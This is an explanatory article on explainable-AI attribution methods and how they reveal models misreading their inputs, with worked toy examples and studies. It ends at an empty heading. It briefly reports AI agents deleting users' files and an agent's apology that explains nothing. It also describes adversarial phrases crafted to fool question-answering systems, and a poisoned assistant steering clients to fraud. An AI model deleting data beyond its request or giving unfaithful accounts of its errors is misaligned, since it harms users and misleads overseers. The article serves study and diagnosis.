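# Using explainable AI to diagnose how black-box models misread their inputs

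## What it means for a model to misread its input

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. It exists largely because machine-learning models are hard to inspect. People can check the rules in a handwritten program, but a model that learned from examples may contain billions of numbers, and nobody can tell its reasons by reading them. One use of XAI is to diagnose a bad answer by investigating whether the problem lies in how the model used its input and, if so, in which part of the input.

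A model misreads its input when its output does not depend on the input in the way it should. The model ignores a part of the input that should matter, relies on a part that should not, or misinterprets a part. The term does not imply that models read as people do.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a simple example of misreading. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated trials. The question needs no specialist knowledge. The wrong answers put too much weight on the short distance and too little on the purpose of the trip.

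### Misreading, missing knowledge and slips

A model can also answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or makes a mistake in a later step, even when it has interpreted the question correctly. Both failures are easy to confuse with a misreading. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives examples from mathematics. A model that computes an area when the question asked for a perimeter has misread the question. One that uses the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference has a gap in its knowledge, and one that sets up 3 × 7 and writes 22 has made an arithmetic error. The first two models both give an area instead of a length, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which error occurred.

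Misreadings are common enough to treat separately from other errors. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) classified by hand the errors in 583 mathematics problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, got wrong. They counted 185 errors in understanding the problem, 32 in mathematical knowledge, 135 in arithmetic or algebra and 230 in logic, with some problems counted in more than one category. The largest group of the 185, with 69 errors, involved figures, tables and charts. In 53 cases the model ignored a stated condition, and in 27 it misinterpreted one. These counts come from a single model that is not recent, so the proportions may not hold for the strongest current systems.

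The boundaries between categories are also unclear. In 31 cases the model added a condition that the problem never stated, which is a failure of understanding but hardly a failure to weigh some part of the text. Another 12 cases of mishandled conditions are classified under logic. Still, other researchers make much the same distinctions. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images, separates question comprehension from both knowledge and reasoning.

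Outside mathematics, the cause of an error can be harder to identify. In two accidents, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer, deleted files. The headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. An agent can mishandle junctions even when it has read its instructions correctly. In the case behind Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the loss of the files doesn't show whether the agent misread the request or understood it and ran the wrong command.

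### Underweighting, overweighting and wrong sense

Underweighting means giving too little influence to a part of the input that should matter. Models' underweighting of the word "not" is well documented. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions, one plain and one negated. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Claude Sonnet 5 did this about 40 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 per cent. The models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Such errors can do harm when the question is about what to do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an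 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation.

A model can misread its input by giving part of it too little weight, even when that part has some effect. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a ...", comparing each model's preference between two candidate answers with and without the negation. Adding the negation moved the preference in the right direction in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs. Yet the models preferred the right answer on only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts, which is close to chance. The negation had an effect, but the models' preference for the familiar answer often outweighed it. A diagnostic test that checked only whether "not" had any effect would miss this problem in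 all six models.

Overweighting is the opposite fault, in which a part of the input that should not matter has too much influence. In the car-wash question, the distance should make no difference, since the car has to be there either way. Li and colleagues varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models and measured how strongly each one preferred walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. In every model, mentioning the car wash lowered the preference for walking by roughly the same amount at all distances, so the preference still depended on distance in the same way. The six models that failed preferred driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. When two considerations compete like this, overweighting one and underweighting the other can be two descriptions of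 the same fault.

A model may give part of its input about as much influence as it should and still misinterpret it. For example, a model that computes an area when asked for a perimeter may be using the word "perimeter" but taking it in the wrong sense. This kind of error is hard to detect with any method that reports only *how much* a word mattered, because the amount can look normal.

### Right answers from wrong readings

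A model can misread its input and still give the right answer. Such cases are named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in the early 1900s as able to read, count and calculate. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst examined him and published his findings in 1907.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that the questioner could see the number and sometimes so that nobody present could. Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8 per cent when the questioner did not. For a card with an 8 on it, he tapped 8 times when the questioner knew the number and 14 times when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89 per cent of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent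 when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. As far as Pfungst could tell, the horse never looked at the objects he was supposed to count.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) brought the name into machine learning. The researchers examined an older type of image classifier, the Fisher vector model, which recognised horses with excellent accuracy on a standard collection of photographs. A map of which pixels had counted towards "horse" highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari,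 the classification changed from "car" to "horse". Accuracy on the test set did not reveal this problem because the test pictures had the same tags.

The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats Clever Hans behaviour as reliance on a shortcut. A model that relies on the tag may fail when it is used outside the laboratory on images of horses without tags.

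Language models can also give correct answers that mislead. One of the seven models in the car-wash study, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly answered "drive", but it only weakly preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. To test how far such answers can mislead, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden obstacle and reversed the right choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored essentially 100 per cent with the obstacle present, but still chose the cautious option in 18 per cent of trials without it. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92 and 31 per cent. Human raters were overcautious about 10 per cent of the time when the obstacle was absent. Li and colleagues did not look inside the models, so their result is evidence about what the answers track, not how the models arrive at them.

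### Black boxes and levels of access

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Idé and Abe (2023) note in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that this may be because they can only query the model, or because they have the code but still do not understand how it works. The second case is normal for large neural networks, even for the people who built them.

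What an investigator can find out depends on what they have access to. With query access alone, they can choose inputs and see outputs. Most current third-party evaluations have only this access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and model designs. An investigator who also has the training data can search it for the source of shortcuts, for instance by counting how many horse pictures carry a tag. With the full weights, which are the numbers that training produced, they can examine the model's computation directly. An investigator can have the weights without the training data, as is often the case with downloaded open-weight models.

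The usual labels for levels of access don't help much either, because papers define them differently. Idé and Abe use "grey-box" for access to a model's internals without its training data, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to logs and prompts without the internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun show why access matters with the example of a financial firm's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused this. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and can report it with much less confidence.

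Methods of diagnosis fall into four families, which differ in the access they need:

| Family of method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Scoring the parts of the input | Queries for scores by deletion; often training data or weights for more elaborate scores |
| Changing the input and watching the output | Queries |
| Tracing the computation inside the model | Full weights |
| Asking a language model for a diagnosis | Queries |

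The elaborate scores include Shapley values and integrated gradients. Shapley values average the effect of one part of the input over many combinations of the other parts. Integrated gradients add up the slope of the output as the input changes from an uninformative one to the real one.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these methods produce explanations, which can sound right to a person while being wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference on this problem, calls an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed and plausible if it convinces people. It gives the example of a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to write new ones for a model's decisions. The program's explanations will tend to sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they match what the model computed.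 Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" where people act on it and the law holds them to it.

An explanation that is implausible but faithful is often the informative kind. The map that highlighted the corner of a horse photograph looked like a malfunction, but it was faithful. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes too far in saying that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, since an explanation can also look absurd because it is wrong. The decisive evidence against the horse classifier came from cutting and pasting the tag, a test that the map had suggested and that could have failed.

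*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for testing explanations by using them to predict what the model will do when someone intervenes on it. The result is usually a degree of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. Some explanation methods fail a much easier test because they give the same output after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers.

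The problem is worse with language models because they explain themselves so fluently. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these self-explanations has put too much emphasis on how convincing they are. The agent that wiped the law professor's notes apologised for deleting the files "through my own carelessness", as quoted in a Tom's Hardware headline. This is what a contrite assistant would say, but it doesn't identify any word the agent misread or any step that went wrong.

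### A toy example

A very small model makes these distinctions exact. Suppose that it scores how strongly a request calls for the action "delete the files", and that it responds to three words, "not", "delete" and "today". Each counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A faulty model and a correct reader use these formulas:

- Faulty model: 0.8·delete − 0.1·not·delete + 0.1·today
- Correct reader: 0.8·delete − 0.8·not·delete

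The product not·delete equals 1 only when both words are present, so "not" affects the score only alongside "delete". The request "do not delete the files today" contains all three words. The faulty model gives it 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, which strongly favors deletion, while the correct model gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The simplest way to find the fault is to remove one word at a time and record how far the score drops. A negative drop means the score rose. This method is called scoring by deletion, or occlusion. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes it as measuring how the output changes when input features are removed.

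| Word removed | Drop in the faulty model | Drop in the correct reader |
|---|---|---|
| "delete" | 0.7 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| "today" | 0.1 | 0 |

The faulty model underweights "not" and slightly overweights "today". Removing "not" raises the score by 0.1, when it should raise it by 0.8. This diagnosis depends on the right-hand column. The −0.1 alone shows only that "not" had a small effect in the right direction. Real models do not come with a correct reader for comparison, so someone has to decide how much the word should have mattered.

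The correct reader uses "delete" even though the word's deletion score is zero. "Not" already cancels "delete", so removing "delete" changes nothing. In a request without "not", removing "delete" would lower the output from 0.8 to 0. A word's deletion score therefore depends on the other words in the request. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the known weaknesses of XAI, since scores for single features often leave out the interactions between them. Deletion scores also don't necessarily add up to the output. In the correct reader, they sum to −0.8, while the output is 0.

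The faulty model in the toy example can also be right for the wrong reason, as Clever Hans was. For "delete the files today", it gives 0.9 and the correct model gives 0.8, and both scores correctly indicate deletion. A test set without negations would never distinguish the two models.

Deletion is less tidy in real text because removing a phrase leaves a gap that the experimenter has to fill. Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal in the car-wash question. Replacing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as replacing the goal when the replacement contradicted the original phrase, but 1.2 to 19 times as much when it was neutral. Li and colleagues concluded that the distance had more influence than the goal, but did not rely on the size of the difference.

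Researchers have four ways to check whether "not" has too little influence in a model whose formula nobody can write down. They can score the parts of the input, as above but with a better calculation. They can make the same request with and without "not" and compare the outputs. If they have access to the weights, they can trace the computation to the place where the influence of "not" fades. They can also ask a language model to diagnose the problem in words. Researchers still dispute whether a score predicts how the model will behave, whether these methods find misreadings that experimenters have planted, and whether they work on models that generate text.

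## The case for scoring each part of the input

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) argues that high accuracy is good evidence only if the test set represents the real task, and that this is hard to check by hand when the set is large. But people can look at a single question and say which words should matter. If each word has an attribution score, a measure of how much it contributed to the model's answer, they can check whether the model relied on those words. A mismatch suggests that the model misread the question, even if its answer is right.

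Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise argue that a few maps of scores can expose a bad strategy in an image classifier that accuracy on a test set hides. The photographs in their horse example had served as a benchmark for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the source tags among nearly 10,000 pictures. They suspect that people checking the data looked at the horses. They concede that scores are a reduced form of explanation, since an ideal one would give the whole causal chain from input to output.

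### Gradients

The toy example scored words by removing them one at a time. An investigator who has the model's weights can instead use the gradient, which gives each input number a slope, or how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. In a linear model, multiplying each input number by its slope gives that number's exact contribution to the output. "Gradient times input" uses the same calculation for nonlinear models. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so a word's score is the sum of these products over its list.

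The faulty toy model was 0.8·delete − 0.1·not·delete + 0.1·today. For the request "do not delete the files today", its slopes are 0.7 for "delete", −0.1 for "not" and 0.1 for "today". Each word has the value 1, so multiplying the slopes by the input doesn't change them. The results match the deletion scores and have the same weakness, because "delete" still scores zero in the correct model.

Slopes also fail where a function has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output depends only on x. Confident classifiers often have this problem, since a probability close to 1 can hardly rise further.

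Lapuschkin and colleagues found a related problem in a network that played the Atari game Breakout. Its gradient map was strongest around the ball rather than on it. The gradient measures where a change in the input would most affect the output, not which parts of the input produced the output.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to measure the slope along a whole route instead of at one point. The route starts at a baseline, an uninformative input such as a black image or an empty question, and runs in a straight line to the real input. The score of input i is:

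scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the route covered. The formula multiplies the distance an input moved by the average slope along the route. For the function that flattens at 1, the slope is 1 in the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 in the second half. The average slope is a half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is full credit.

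In the toy example the baseline is a request with all three words absent. At fraction α of the route, each word has the value α:

- The slope for "delete" is 0.8 − 0.1α, which averages 0.75.
- The slope for "not" is −0.1α, which averages −0.05.
- The slope for "today" is 0.1 throughout.

The three scores sum to 0.8, the output for the full request minus the output for the baseline. This always holds for integrated gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness. A computer approximates the integral by averaging slopes at a number of steps, usually 20 to 300, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to roughly the difference between the two outputs, the user needs more steps.

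The scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and contains no signal of its own. For text, they used all-zero embeddings. No typed text could produce this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defends integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution method should have. It relies on these properties because every test considered left it unclear whether a strange result came from the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method. One property is that a part of the input should get a non-zero score if it is the only part that differs from the baseline and the output differs too. Another is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical scores, however their internals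 differ. A third is that two parts of the input that play exactly the same role should get equal scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain sets of requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to these claims, and it proves four repaired versions. The modified mathematical case supports one way of dividing up the output, provided the user accepts the requirements and has picked a baseline.

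The method also exposed faults in models from the start. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they required, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which should not happen. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

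### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method adds the parts of the input one by one and records how much each changes the output. It then averages each part's changes over every possible order of adding the parts.

In the faulty toy model, "today" adds 0.1 no matter when it is added. If "delete" comes before "not", "delete" adds 0.8 and "not" adds −0.1. If "not" comes before "delete", "not" adds nothing and "delete" adds 0.7. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so "delete" averages 0.75 and "not" averages −0.05. These scores match those from integrated gradients. The table compares them with gradient times input for both toy models.

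| Word | Faulty model, gradient × input | Faulty model, integrated gradients or Shapley | Correct reader, gradient × input | Correct reader, integrated gradients or Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delete" | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "not" | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| "today" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Unlike the deletion scores, the new scores add up to the output, and they no longer make "delete" look irrelevant in the correct reader. They also show the fault clearly, since "not" scores −0.05 when it should score −0.4. But this score differs from the effect of removing "not" from this request, which is −0.1, because both methods split the joint effect of "not" and "delete" equally between the two words.

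The two methods generally agree only on formulas like this one. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the function must be a sum of products in which each variable appears at most once, plus separate functions of single variables. Neural networks rarely have this form. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

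The agreement follows from a theorem by Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. A word's Shapley value is its expected effect on the output when every other word is present with probability t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. For the toy formulas, the expected effect at each t equals the slope at fraction t of the way along the straight route.

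Written as a formula, the Shapley value of part i among n parts is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the output when only those parts are present. The number of sets doubles with each added part, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical, and software estimates the sum from a sample of the sets. Someone also has to define the output when parts are missing. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several definitions, including one that replaces each missing part with a baseline value and another that averages over randomly drawn baselines.

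The best-known version, SHAP, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It uses the model's expected output given only the parts that are present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the user has defined what it means for a part to be absent, Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, missing parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more.

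### LIME

LIME needs only queries, so it works on models whose weights are secret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For text it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of words masked out.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
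4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of a limited number of words.

The coefficients of that formula are the scores. For an image, the program masks patches of similar pixels instead of words.

If LIME uses all eight possible maskings of the toy request and weights them equally, the best linear formula for the faulty model is 0.025 + 0.75·delete − 0.05·not + 0.1·today. The coefficients match the Shapley values, but the formula predicts 0.825 for the full request, while the model's actual output is 0.8. If LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, the scores for "delete" and "not" move towards the deletion scores of 0.7 and −0.1. The result depends on a weighting that the user has to choose.

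Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the fit return Shapley values exactly. With three words, the six partial maskings get equal weight, and the formula must match the model's output exactly for the empty and the full request. They call this method Kernel SHAP.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's scores were faithful by applying it to simple classifiers whose important words they already knew. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. They also noted that LIME can't explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro" by selecting patches of the image, because the cue is the colour of the whole picture.

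### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The horse classifier is the best-known success of attribution scores. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it, in a comparison of the Fisher vector model with a deep neural network. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model to the pixels. The two models had almost equal average precision on horses, at 80.5 and 81.6 per cent, so their scores gave little reason to choose between them. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse instead of the tag, and its decision barely changed when the researchers removed the tag.

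The Fisher vector model had a similar problem with boats, which it recognised largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. It classified an image of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Unlike the tag, water is related to the object, because boats really are found on it. Whether a classifier should rely on water depends on where people will use the classifier, which a heatmap does not show.

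Bach and colleagues also tested the heatmaps by replacing regions of the pictures with random content, starting with the highest-scoring regions. The model's output fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. Beating a random order is a weak test, but it shows that the heatmaps contained information about what the model used.

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a way to sort them, which they call spectral relevance analysis. The program computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each to the ones it most resembles. It then looks for well-separated groups and presents them to a person. For horses it found four:

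- a horse with a rider
- a tag in an upright picture
- a tag in a wide picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition

Sorting the heatmaps also revealed a fault in the deep network, which had seemed sound, unlike the other model. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. The method probably suits tags and borders particularly well, because it groups heatmaps by where the high scores lie, and a shortcut that moved around the picture would be harder to group.

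### Newsgroup headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in text. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

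To measure the harm done by the misleading words, the researchers tested two classifiers on 819 web pages about each subject. One was trained on the original posts and the other on posts with many of the misleading words removed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

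Held-out accuracy favoured the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues then showed explanations from both classifiers to people recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Most picked the better classifier. In another experiment, similar recruits improved the bad classifier by marking words for removal, in three rounds totalling about 11 minutes. This is strong evidence for the practical value of scores, because the web pages gave an independent measure of which classifier was better. It is weaker evidence for LIME in particular, since a simpler word-removal method also helped people choose correctly.

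In a more famous example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the ten were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with the image patches highlighted by LIME.

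| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers built the bad classifier on purpose to see whether the students would notice, though the story is often retold as an accidental discovery. The same students answered both times, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from having longer to think. Nearly half had already suspected the snow from the predictions alone. Still, the number who suspected it rose from 12 to 25, a large increase that is hard to attribute entirely to a second look. A larger body of experiments tests how well scores expose planted shortcuts in general.

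### Words that make the answer worse

A score can also identify a part of the input that pushes the model towards a mistake. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) looked for words that did this in film reviews. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in how well the model predicted the correct label. The score was positive if the prediction got worse without the word and negative if it got better.

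The most harmful words for their best model were ones that usually express an opinion but did not do so in context. The model did better on "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review, without the word "revelatory". It did better on "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a positive one, without "skip". From such cases Li, Monroe and Jurafsky identified four patterns of error:

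- The word describes the story and not the film, such as "shame" in a review of a drama about hatred.
- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The word appears in an ironic remark or one about what ought to be the case, such as "i should be enjoying this".
- The word belongs to a concession, as "revelatory" does.

In several of these cases the model took a word in the wrong sense, which usually can't be determined from scores alone. People used the scores to find the word, then read the sentence to work out the sense. The method also needs the correct label, because without it nobody can tell whether a change in the output is an improvement. The scores can therefore help diagnose a known error, but they can't be used to detect one.

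### Did the model understand the question?

Mudrakarta and colleagues made the fullest attempt to turn scores into a method of diagnosis. They first used integrated gradients to see which words of a question a model relied on. They then looked for weaknesses in that pattern, such as reliance on unimportant words, and changed the questions to exploit them. They applied this method to three systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. All three systems date from 2018 or earlier, and none wrote free text as a chat assistant does, so the results are dated, but they remain the clearest demonstration of what the approach can do.

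#### Questions about images

The image system answered 61.1 per cent of questions correctly on a standard dataset, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best system of the time. It chose from the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. The baseline was the same image with an empty question, so the scores measured only the influence of the words. For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the system correctly answered "very", but hardly any of the words had high scores. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the system was ignoring the rest. They asked how *spherical* the bricks were, and then how fast the bricks were *speaking*, and the answer was still "very".

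They call this overstability, meaning that the output stays the same when a change in the input's meaning should alter it. To measure it across the dataset, they listed the words that most often received the top score and deleted all other words from every question. When they kept only the first word on the list, "color", the system retained more than half of its original accuracy. The next words were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspect that the system used such words to work out what type of answer to give, then chose an answer of that type to suit the image.

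With empty questions, the system still kept 44.3 per cent of its accuracy, so most of the accuracy that remained in the "color" test came from the image and from common answers. The "color" result is therefore better evidence that the system neglected questions in general than that it depended heavily on one word. Mudrakarta and colleagues also did not score questions whose answer stayed the same when they were emptied, because the scores mean little when the input and the baseline give the same answer. Those are the cases in which the system ignored the question most completely, and emptying the question is enough to find them.

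In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". On average across ten such nouns, the system kept the same answer for 75.6 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. A system that used the subject properly should have changed its answer more often, although many of the new questions made no sense and a system limited to a fixed list of answers has few ways to signal that.

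The system also made the opposite mistake of giving generic words too much weight. The researchers used those words to write phrases that added nothing to the question. "In not a lot of words" cut accuracy to 35.5 per cent, "in not many words" to 32.5 per cent and "what is the answer to" to 31.7 per cent. The system answered only 19 per cent of questions correctly with all three phrases, tried one at a time. With three phrases such as "tell me", built from low-scoring words, that figure was still 46.9 per cent.

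#### Questions about tables

The table system, Neural Programmer, turned a question into a short program that selected rows and columns from a table. It answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly, the best result at the time for a system trained only on final answers. Integrated gradients linked each step of the program to words in the question. Some links made no sense. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation called "next", and removing "at" led to a wrong answer. Removing function words like "at" from all questions lowered accuracy to 28.5 per cent, which matters because people often leave these words out when they type a search.

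Adding empty phrases did far more harm. The researchers built these phrases from words that triggered irrelevant operations, such as "not" and "same", and placed them before or after the question. The table shows the combined results alongside those for images.

| Phrases added to the question | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on tables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| Built from high-scoring or triggering words | 19% | 3.3% |
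| Built from low-scoring words | 46.9% | 27.1% |

The scores also exposed right answers that the system reached for the wrong reason. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, Neural Programmer excluded the last row of the table and then, triggered mainly by the word "gold", selected the first. The answer was correct because the table happened to list nations in order of gold medals. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the system on versions of the tables that other researchers had altered, accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 per cent. So nearly a third of its correct answers had depended on features of the tables such as the order of their rows.

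Part of the program did not depend on the question. When the researchers supplied an empty question, the system still produced a program, and on average 36.9 per cent of the operations in its programs for real questions matched this default. In tables with columns such as "gold", "silver" and "bronze", it tended to exclude the last row, presumably because medal tables often end with a row of totals. In a table without totals, excluding the last row could remove the right answer.

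#### Questions about passages

The third system found answers in passages of text. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that such systems often fail when someone adds a misleading sentence to the passage, one that resembles an answer but leaves the true answer unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether scores could predict which sentences would fool the system. One question asked whom Kubiak had replaced following Super Bowl XXIV, and "Super" had a low score in it. Adding a sentence about who replaced whom after "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the system, as one would expect if the system hardly used the word that distinguished the two events.

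They then examined 1,000 misleading sentences, of which 508 had fooled the system. The attacks failed 63 per cent of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that scored highly in the question, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The researchers also made several failed attacks succeed by putting the high-scoring words back. For example, a sentence that ranked Adelaide "in New Zealand" did not change the answer to a question about Australia, but a version that said "in Australia" did.

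This is a fairer test than the empty phrases, because the sentences came from other people's work and not from a search for the system's weak points. It is still not conclusive, since a sentence that contains more of the question's words is more likely to mislead a system that matches words, whatever their scores. The comparison does not show whether the scores or the number of shared words made the difference. Some of the repaired sentences also moved to the start of the passage, which may have helped them.

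Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018), in *How much should you ask?*, used LIME instead of integrated gradients and found the same overstability in a different reading-comprehension system. They removed words from each question, lowest-scoring first, for as long as the answer stayed correct. In some cases they could remove more than 90 per cent of the words. "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" shrank to "type", and the system still answered "sedimentary". About a third of the shortest questions that the system still answered correctly had only one word.

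Basaj and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared at least one word with the correct one, so the figures are somewhat inflated. They also point out that the passages were short and covered one subject. If a passage mentions only one type of something, the word "type" in the question is enough to find the answer. The fault then lies as much in the dataset as in the system, because training on such passages does little to teach the system to use the question's other words.

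### The reply to doubters

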